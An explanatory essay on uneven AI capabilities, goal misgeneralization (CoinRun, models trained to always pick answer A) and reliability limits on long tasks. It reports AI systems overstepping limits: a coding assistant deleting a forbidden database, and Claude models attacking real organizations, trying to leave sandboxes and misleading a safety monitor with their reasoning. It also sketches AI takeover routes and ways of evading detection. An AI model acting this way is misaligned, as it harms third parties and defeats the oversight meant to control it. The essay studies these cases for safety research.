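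A more serious example is the Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database after being told not to. A competent human programmer would normally have followed that instruction, since people who can write software can also understand that a database is off limits. The assistant's skill at coding did not guarantee that it would obey.

### Can experienced users learn the limits?

People routinely use very uneven tools safely. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, give the example of a calculator. People aren't misled by its unevenness, because they know what it is for. They argue that users need a clear picture of where a system fails, and that users can get one through experience even when the system's pattern of failures is nothing like a person's.

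Some evidence suggests that people get better results with an AI system when they understand its abilities. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a study in which players who judged an AI agent's abilities more accurately won more often, though better players may also be better judges. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some participants looked for an AI partner's limits by testing it on moves that seemed obvious before deciding what to trust it with.

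Testing a system on obvious cases is a sensible way to screen out a poor one, but passing those tests is weak evidence of an uneven system's other abilities. Many users don't test at all. The first-time users of AI agents in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) formed their expectations from results, after the agent had acted. Learning this way does little harm when the agent is drafting an email, but it can do serious harm when the agent is working on a database.

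As a system improves, its users also take longer to learn where it fails. If a system is wrong on 3% of one kind of task, a user who checks ten answers has a 74% chance of seeing no mistakes. If the next version is wrong on 1%, the user could check 30 answers and still have the same chance of seeing none. And in Humanity's First Exam, a model that failed one question usually got its close variants right, so even seeing a mistake may do little to help the user predict how the system will do on the next task.

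People can also misjudge a model by relying on their experience with an earlier version. A user who had learned to trust GPT-6 Astra with simple mathematics at low effort would have been wrong to trust GPT-6.2 Astra in the same way, because it was much less reliable at that setting. News about an upgrade may make this problem worse. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that strong benchmark results can lead people to expect similar gains on untested tasks. It also cites an experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

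Experience therefore best teaches people where a system will fail when they do the same narrow job many times with the same version and quickly find out whether each answer was right. A company can create some of these conditions by testing every new model on a set of its own past cases with known answers before staff rely on it.

### Would people trust a balanced system too much?

People could more safely generalize from one task to another with a balanced system, because its results on the first task would be a fair guide to its results on the second. They could still trust it too much for other reasons.

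People might stop checking a system's work if it is rarely wrong. Suppose they check 80% of the work of a system that is wrong 5% of the time, and catch every mistake in what they check. Mistakes then remain in 1% of its work. If a better system is wrong only 2% of the time, but people trust it enough to check only 20% of its work, mistakes remain in 1.6%. This danger comes from a low error rate more than from balanced capabilities. Among systems that are equally reliable on every task, it would apply to one that is right 95% of the time, but hardly to one that is right 75% of the time, because users would often see mistakes.

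A system can also be balanced in the sense that its strengths and weaknesses match people's, which Morris and colleagues call a smooth profile. Its failures would be easier to anticipate but harder to catch, since many would be on questions that the person checking can't answer either. Anthis and colleagues note that a person and an AI with the same knowledge may do no better together than either would alone. An uneven system's mistakes can be easier to catch. If a model miscounts the coffee mugs in a picture, for example, anyone who looks at the picture can see the error.

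Absurd mistakes might be useful if they kept people alert. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that was supposed to spot people near railway tracks. They lowered their ratings by about 30 points when it missed someone barely visible, and by about 12 more when the person was easy to see.

But lower ratings don't necessarily change what people do. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid an average of $0.23, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In this setting, people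 trusted the tool little or no more when its pattern of errors was human-like.

The number of failures mattered more, but arguably less than it should have. When failures rose from one in ten to five in ten, the average bid fell by only 6 cents, although an attempt would be worth 20 cents less if the tool kept the same success rate on the new diagrams. But in both versions, the failures depended on the size of the diagram, so the pattern was easy to learn. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing patterns that are harder to learn, which would be closer to how language models fail.

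## When skill carries over to new conditions but the intended aim does not

An AI system can keep all its skills in new conditions and still do harm, because it may use them for something its designers didn't want. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in a town where every customer has a red front door. The robot may learn to take parcels to the customer's door or to the nearest red door, and nobody in that town could tell which it had learned. The company then sends the robot to another town, where the doors come in many colors and the pavements are icy.

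### Two kinds of robustness

Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019), a short post about systems that learn their own objectives, proposes measuring robustness along two axes instead of one. The first is roughly capability, or whether the system stays competent when conditions change. The second is alignment, or whether it still pursues the intended aim. Each can hold or fail, which gives four cases.

| | Aims for the customer's door | Aims for the nearest red door |
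|---|---|---|
| Keeps its footing on ice | Delivers the parcel | Gives the parcel to a stranger |
| Slips on ice | Falls over on the way to the right house | Falls over on the way to the wrong house |

An ordinary measure of robustness would score three of these cases the same, because the customer gets no parcel in any of them. But a robot lying on the pavement is easy to notice, and the company can collect the parcel. If the parcel contains medicine, giving it to a stranger could be much worse. An engineer who fixed only the robot's balance could therefore make it more dangerous. Mikulik similarly concludes that, for some systems, people might prefer complete confusion in new situations to competent pursuit of the wrong aim. A very capable system with the wrong aim might, for example, interfere with attempts to shut it down.

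*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) argues that a competent system with a wrong aim can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. This claim is about worst cases, and an accident can still do more harm in a particular case, since a self-driving car that loses control at high speed does more harm than one that drives carefully to the wrong address.

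### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues an aim its designers did not intend. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent had to learn to run and jump well in general rather than memorize a few routes.

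The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

To find out what the agent was aiming for, the team made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so it seemed to have learned to move right. The agent also had a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The two components had learned different wrong aims, so an engineer who looked only at the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

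In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training. When the team made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. In a third game, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices fit the training equally well, so nobody could have predicted from the rewards alone which one the agent would make.

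Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. But to add this variety, the developer first has to notice which two things always occur together, as with the surgical ink in photographs of moles.

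*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a shift in which situations that distinguish the intended aim from a wrong one make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Suppose a system with the wrong aim fails in every such situation and succeeds in all others. If α is 0.1% and β is 95%, it fails in 1 of every 1,000 situations during training and 950 of every 1,000 in deployment.

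### Telling a wrong aim from a lack of skill

A test score may not show which kind of failure has occurred. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin was placed randomly, because an agent running to the right often bumps into it. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59.13% might think the agent was trying to get the coin and wasn't very good at it.

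Some commenters on Mikulik's post question whether the two axes can be separated. One gave the example of a classifier that misjudges a picture of a panda, and called it a pure failure of capability. Another asked why it wasn't a failure of aim, if the aim was to classify pandas accurately. The problem is more serious for a system that plans badly. Suppose a robot is trying to reach its charger but always stops at a sofa because its planning program can't find a way around it. An observer who assumed that the robot planned perfectly would conclude that its aim was to reach the sofa.

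The reply was that people usually have more evidence than behavior alone. They can try another prompt, train the system a little more or, with this robot, install a better planner. If the robot then goes to the charger, its aim was already right. This answers the practical worry better than the philosophical one, since someone must still judge whether a change helped the system plan or gave it a new aim.

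Langosco and colleagues also tried to make the distinction mathematical. Given the path τ that a system takes, they compare

*p*(τ if the system is pursuing some goal) and *p*(τ if it is following fixed rules without a goal).

One method counts a failure as goal misgeneralization if the system scores badly but is more likely than not to be pursuing a goal. In a test on a small grid of squares, one simulated system reliably went to where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another system got stuck when its starting point moved, and its probability was only 0.07. The method needs a list of possible goals and an estimate of how plausible each one is. These are easy to write for a small grid, but in a large environment the calculation quickly becomes impossible.

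A wrong aim can also keep a system from detecting that something is wrong. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent request help from a supervisor. This consistently improved its results, but when the decision to request help was based on the agent's internal state, the requests came only after the agent had made mistakes. The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all, so a coin in an unusual place would not prompt a request.

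### Language models that always choose A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned arithmetic word problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with reinforcement learning. In some training runs, the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn just as much by always choosing A as by solving the problems.

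The team then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. A copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained on shuffled answers got about 67% right. The copy trained with the correct answer always at A chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, close to guessing.

Some of these models could still do the arithmetic. They wrote reasoning that led to the right answer, then chose A anyway. The table gives the share of test questions on which a language model, judging the reasoning, found this mismatch.

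| Model | Trained on shuffled answers | Trained with the answer always at A | After retraining on shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

The exact figures are uncertain, because a stricter check, which looked for the right number in the reasoning, found a mismatch on only 19% of questions for the 3-billion-parameter model. But both checks show a large increase. The larger Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut. Llama 3.1 didn't, even though it is slightly larger than one of them, so size can't be the only factor.

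The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, logic and similar topics, the smallest model in the table went from choosing A 27% of the time to 77%. When given a choice between a harmful act and honest work, it chose the harmful act 84% of the time when that was option A, and never when it was option B. An evaluator who tried only one order would have concluded either that the model usually chooses the harmful act or that it never does.

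Retraining on shuffled answers helped some models more than others. Two of the three runs of the smallest model still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. Mishra and colleagues warn that a model can appear unbiased on the kind of question used in its training and still be biased on other kinds.

These are small models, and no developer would deliberately put every right answer in the same place. Choosing A is also more like a habit than a goal. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a related effect, *emergent misalignment*, in which training a language model on a narrow subject leads to broad misbehavior. Training data that has caused it includes harmful advice and examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

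### The Golem problem

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that carries out orders without understanding what the person giving them really wants. Morris and colleagues describe a similar "Golem Problem" in AI systems that have great skill but little awareness of context. Such a system may have exactly the aim stated in its instructions, but it lacks a sense of what their writer would have ruled out if asked.

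Such a system doesn't fit neatly into Mikulik's four cases. If awareness of context is another skill, the system has an uneven profile and a more balanced one would be safer. But a system might be able to judge the context and still not act on it, and then making it more skilled wouldn't help. Morris and colleagues describe the problem as a possibility and leave later research to test how unevenness relates to real risks. Some incidents in 2026 provide evidence about which explanation is right.

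### Claude's attacks on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. In September, Anthropic's longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

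In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and said it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now blamed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it persists with a task even when this could cause harm.

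The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository and later got into a security company's live database. It kept saying that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic showed the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time, to other copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to be probably from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real at only 1% of its steps.

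The model could therefore recognize a real system but wasn't doing so, and recognizing one did not reliably change what it did. When Anthropic reran a key decision with stronger evidence that the target was real, the model said in 88% of reruns that the target might be real, up from about 11%. It still went outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet made it drop its original plan every time, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

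A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model at once in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, and in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but mistakenly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. More evidence that the company was real made hardly any difference. A notice saying that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A warning that worked on one model might therefore do little to stop the other.

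In both cases, skills from training exercises worked on the real internet, but the limits that made those exercises harmless didn't hold. Anthropic found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the task or tried to hide what they were doing. That fits the Golem problem, except that Mythos 5 could judge its surroundings much better than its behavior suggested.

Claude's training may offer a parallel to the coin example. Many of its training environments are simulated, so a model that assumes its environment isn't real will usually be right during training. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behavior by claiming that a website or application was fake. But this became less common as training went on, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause.

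The incidents are weak evidence of how often such behavior occurs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, but this doesn't give a failure rate, since few of the models in those transcripts would have had the chance to behave this way. The models in the four incidents had been told to attack something and were running without their usual safeguards. A hidden internet connection can't explain all such behavior, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the testers had deliberately given it access.

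Anthropic later built two simulated tests to compare its models. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise was outside the permitted area. In the other, a model could finish an ordinary technical task only by trying to escape its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
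| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and behaved much better in both tests, so greater skill doesn't have to make this problem worse. But its perfect record in the sandbox test would have been a poor guide to its behavior in the hacking exercise. The figures also need caution because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models that misbehaved described at least part of their surroundings as fake, correctly this time. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though it has agreed to let the independent evaluator METR investigate the incidents.

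### When one part of a safety system outgrows another

People often try to make a powerful AI system safe by having something else check its work. In 2018, the researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that such arrangements may depend on their parts having similar abilities. He called an arrangement that doesn't depend on this *robust to relative scale*.

Suppose one AI system writes plans and another checks them for flaws. Out of 100 plans, 10 have a serious flaw, and the checker catches 95% of these, so on average 0.5 flawed plans get through. A new version of the planner makes half as many flawed plans, but their flaws are subtler, and the old checker catches only 60% of them. Now 2 flawed plans in 100 get through, four times as many as before, even though the planner has improved and the checker hasn't changed.

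This is unevenness between the parts of a system. Something similar could happen inside a single model if a skill such as hacking grew faster than the judgment that keeps it within bounds.

Anthropic ran a check of this kind in its investigation, putting the incident records through one of its monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

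A gap in ability may not explain the monitor's failure, since it could recognize the danger once the misleading reasoning was removed. But hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a complete solution. In the third incident, the monitor caught an internal research model only because it could read the model's eventual admission that it had attacked a real company.

### Which generalizes further, skill or aim?

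Some researchers expect a system's skills to carry over to new conditions more easily than its aims. One reason is that the system gets feedback on mistakes of skill. If the delivery robot misjudges the ice, it falls over and can learn to walk differently. If it takes a parcel to the wrong red door, it gets no sign that anything went wrong, so nothing prompts it to change. Another reason is that almost any difficult task can teach general problem-solving, even if the scoring has mistakes, while training teaches the right aim only if the rewards specify it quite precisely. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

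Others think that aims can carry over at least as well as skills. Judging whether something is good is often easier than doing it, so a model may learn what people want before it learns to do difficult work. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about what people value and object to, which the CoinRun agent was not. Giving a language model the intended aim may therefore only require training it to act on what it has already learned.

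Anthropic has some evidence for this more optimistic view. It took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued the training with a wider range of exercises in good behavior. In some exercises of this kind, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting that. The average score for biased reasoning in separate test scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Anthropic had left some early exercises of this type out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake.

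A model can know what people want and still not do it. Mythos 5 could recognize real systems but attacked them anyway, and some of the models that Mishra and colleagues trained worked out the right answer and then chose A. Emergent misalignment also shows that training on one subject can change a model's behavior in many others, for better or worse, so aims evidently can generalize widely. But skill is useful to a system whatever its aim, so training can improve the skill without settling which aim the system has.

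### Systematic and erratic failures

A system that consistently pursues the wrong aim will fail in much the same way every time. Hägele and colleagues doubt that advanced AI will usually fail this way. They tested models from 2025 on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, and split the models' errors into a systematic part (bias) and a random part (variance). Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected. The researchers expect failures on long, difficult tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

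They also ran an experiment to find out whether models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily. They trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point, *b*, of a bowl-shaped surface:

*f*(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *b*)ᵀ *A* (*x* − *b*),

where *x* is the current position and the matrix *A* makes the bowl steeper in some directions than in others. Each model predicted a step, moved there and predicted the next one. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster. They got better at heading for the right place sooner than they got better at staying on course.

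In this experiment, though, every training example pointed to the right place, so it couldn't produce anything like the CoinRun agent, whose training fit two aims equally well. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They believe their tasks rewarded what people wanted, and they worry that systematic error would come to dominate in capable models whose training rewards the wrong thing.

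The two kinds of failure call for different precautions. Suppose a company's work consists of 100 equally common types of task, and two systems each fail 2% of the time. System S always fails on two of the types and never on the others, while system E fails at random on 2% of tasks of every type.

- If the company knows which two types S fails on, it can predict every failure. If it tests only 50 types, chosen at random, there is a 25% chance that it will miss both.
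- Nobody can predict E's individual failures, but the company can estimate its failure rate by testing any type of task often enough.
- Running E three times and taking the majority answer reduces its failure rate to about 0.12%. Doing the same with S changes nothing.

Majority voting works for answers but not for most actions, because an action such as deleting a database takes effect the first time a system does it. Systematic failures can also be more hazardous if thousands of copies of a system make the same mistake at once.

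The Claude incidents show signs of both systematic and random error. In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its fictional target, which suggests a systematic error. The internal research model stopped when it recognized a real company, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have about a 32% chance of still going after 200 actions, and would almost certainly stop eventually. If the same bias kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

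## How weak spots limit harm, and where that protection ends

An AI system that can't carry out a harmful plan alone needs people to fill its gaps, and those people may notice what is going on or refuse to help. Weak spots can therefore protect against harm, but they work much better against some kinds than others.

### The case for gaps

Skorburg considers four routes to an AI takeover. AI systems could secretly run a criminal business, become indispensable to government officials, behave well until robots can do without human supply chains, or compromise every computer on Earth at once. All four demand great reliability, much of it in social and political settings, where AI has improved more slowly than in mathematics and code. To run a criminal business, for example, a system would have to write software, move money, deal with suppliers and recover from setbacks for years without getting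 caught. Skorburg therefore thinks human extinction is very unlikely, though a catastrophe that people could recover from is likely.

*AI's Reliability Gap* (Witkin, 2026) supports a similar argument with ten benchmarks of realistic work. On τ-bench Banking, which simulates customer service at a financial company, the best model completed about 37% of tasks on a single try. On AA-Briefcase, which consists of long office projects, the best model completed 3%. A takeover would require thousands or even millions of high-stakes actions to go right, and Witkin doubts that systems like these could manage it.

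The 3% may sound worse than it is, because a project counts as complete only if the model meets every criterion. If a project had 30 criteria, a model with an 89% chance of meeting each one would meet them all only 3% of the time. The benchmark results also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

Witkin expects reliability to keep lagging, partly because much office work has no answer a program can check, but admits that nobody can be confident about this. Businesses also change, so expensive training for one way of working can go out of date. Witkin also thought the US government's suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 might keep later models from most users, but that reason weakened when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

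Weak spots also cause failures that people can learn from while little is at stake. Waymo had fewer than 5,000 taxis when some of them drove into closed freeway lanes, and the company soon took them all off freeways. The same weakness would have been far more dangerous in a fleet of a million. Some philosophers have suggested that it might be better to let small AI accidents happen than to prevent them, and to use the accidents to win support for banning dangerous research. That plan fails if the worst accident comes first, or if the small ones have different causes and give no warning of it.

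Supervision is also easiest to justify while systems are unreliable, because having a person approve each step of an agent's plan then improves the work enough to be worth the effort. Those approvals may also guard against a rare disaster, but a company may drop them once ordinary mistakes become uncommon.

These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured whether more uneven systems cause less harm.

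### Gaps that don't stop the work

A gap in a system's abilities protects people only if the system stops when it reaches the gap or somebody notices that it hasn't, and agents often don't stop. Witkin gives figures from Human-in-Loop-Bench, the missing-information test that Skorburg cites. Models solved about 75% to 89% of its programming and database tasks at least once in three tries when they had all the information, but 4% to 24% when they had to ask for some of it.

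Other gaps are hard to see in the finished work. On SusVibes, a test of 200 programming tasks, the best agent's code worked 72.6% of the time but was secure only 29% of the time. A customer could try a program, see that it works, and not learn about its security hole until someone exploits it. This weakness creates a hazard without limiting what the agent can do.

### How errors add up over long tasks

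If every step of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This is the mathematical core of the reliability-gap argument, and it helps explain why companies often have a person step in after ten steps or fewer. But the table also shows how the protection can disappear, since each tenfold cut in the error rate lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. A system that went from 99% to 99.9% success per step might seem hardly any better on short tasks, yet it would go from almost never finishing a 1,000-step task to finishing more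 than a third of the time.

Checking can cut the error rate this much without a better model. Suppose the agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, but a checker catches 90% of the mistakes and the agent redoes those steps. The error rate falls to about 0.1%, so the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%. If the checker catches only half the mistakes, the figure is about 60%.

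A reader commenting on Witkin's essay points out that the software industry already works this way. Programmers constantly make mistakes, and testing and review reduce them to an acceptable level. The reader suggests giving these jobs to different models with little shared context, though the cost may still be too high. Using different models should help, but less than if their errors were unrelated.

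Retrying also works only if the agent can undo its mistakes. The compounding of errors over long tasks therefore offers the most protection where mistakes are hard to detect or permanent, which is also where accidents do the most damage.

### What METR's time horizons add

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, using tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has people do most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the task's length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50% and 80%.

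GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. If the risk of failure per minute of human work were constant, the 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes:

137 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 44.

GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than the simple arithmetic suggests, but it should have been more reliable on very long ones. For a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant risk of failure gives a 0.1% chance of success, while a curve of METR's type drawn through GPT-5's two horizons gives about 13%. The 13% figure is an extrapolation, but it shows how much the argument that failure on long tasks limits harm depends on assuming a constant risk.

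The assumption of constant risk can also lead to overestimates of a model's success rate. In LOCA-Bench, another of Witkin's benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks when given 8,000 tokens of material and 14.7% when given 256,000. If every 8,000 tokens had carried the same 4% risk of failure, it would have completed about 27% of the longer tasks.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range, so a small change in success rate could change the horizon a lot.

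Horizons have since grown much longer and harder to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could still make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

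If the trend continues, the gap between the two horizons only delays reliable performance. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, or roughly two and a half doublings. At the doubling time of four months given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems would succeed at a task four times out of five about ten months after they could do it half the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two horizons gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, so getting from 50% to 99% reliability at a given task length would take about eight doublings, or almost three years. These estimates also assume that horizons at every level of reliability grow at the same speed, which METR expects because the trends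 at 50% and 80% are similar.

Ordinary work may be further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons projected from METR's tests with data on work inside two AI companies. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months. But OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026, so the gap was widening and the delay could be much longer.

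METR's own tests suggest that AI models are still weak at some open-ended tasks. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. One was to design new tests for AI models, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did see progress in the test designs, rating those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

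In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In late 2026, people were still doing work that the best models couldn't. This result supports the claim that AI depends on people, but it doesn't measure how much harm that dependence prevents.

### Accidents depend on the floor, misuse on the ceiling

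Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task 30% of the time, and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%,

while the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000.

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A company that uses the system for its daily work needs it to succeed every time. Misuse therefore depends mainly on the ceiling, and accidents mainly on the floor. If the success rate rises from 5% to 30%, the attacker's chance over ten tries rises from 40% to 97%, but the company still can't use the system without checking everything. Weak spots that keep a system out of ordinary offices may do little to keep it away from criminals. (Accidents caused by a wrong aim are an exception, because greater skill can make them worse.)

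These figures depend heavily on the tries being independent. If the system always succeeds on some tasks and never on others, further tries change nothing. The table shows three ways the same 30% average could arise.

| Pattern of success | At least one success in ten tries | Ten successes in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance on every task | 97% | 0.0006% |
| Always on a fifth of tasks, half the time on another fifth, never on the rest | 40% | 20% |
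| Always on 30% of tasks, never on the rest | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, the ceiling and the floor are the same, and the asymmetry between accidents and misuse disappears.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. METR found that, of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed third, it would have a 67% chance of at least one success in ten tries at a random task, and a 33% chance of succeeding all ten times. If every try instead had an independent 50% chance of success, these figures would be 99.9% and 0.1%. Six runs per task can't establish that a system always succeeds, though, because a system that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six.

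The τ-bench Banking results also count against independence. The best model completed 37% of tasks on one try and about 21% four times in a row, while independent tries at equally difficult tasks would give 2%. On TaxBench, a test of real tax work, the best model was right 78% of the time on one try and 29% of the time on five in a row, which is exactly what independence predicts if the model had about the same 78% chance on every question. That would be surprising, since some questions are presumably easier than others. Someone may have calculated the 29% from the 78% instead of measuring it.

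Even when a model's attempts at a task are not fully independent, it may solve many more tasks occasionally than it solves reliably. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 (74%) at least some of the time but only four (21%) reliably, according to Cotra. The model could therefore help someone who needed a single success with many more of these tasks than someone who needed consistent results.

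An attacker may also be able to change targets. Suppose a system can always break into 30% of companies and never into the others. Retrying the same company doesn't help, but a criminal who tries ten different companies has a 97% chance of getting into at least one. The asymmetry applies again for criminals who don't care which company they rob. It is weaker for someone who needs to break into one particular company or solve one particular scientific problem.

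The attacker must also be able to retry easily and recognize success. A hacker knows at once whether a password works, but someone following instructions for a chemical weapon may need a dangerous experiment to find out whether they are correct. Failed attempts can also alert the victim. An AI system that had to stay hidden for a year, with a 99% chance of avoiding detection each day, would succeed only 2.6% of the time. Among a thousand independent copies, about 26 would succeed, unless people learned from catching the early ones how to find the rest.

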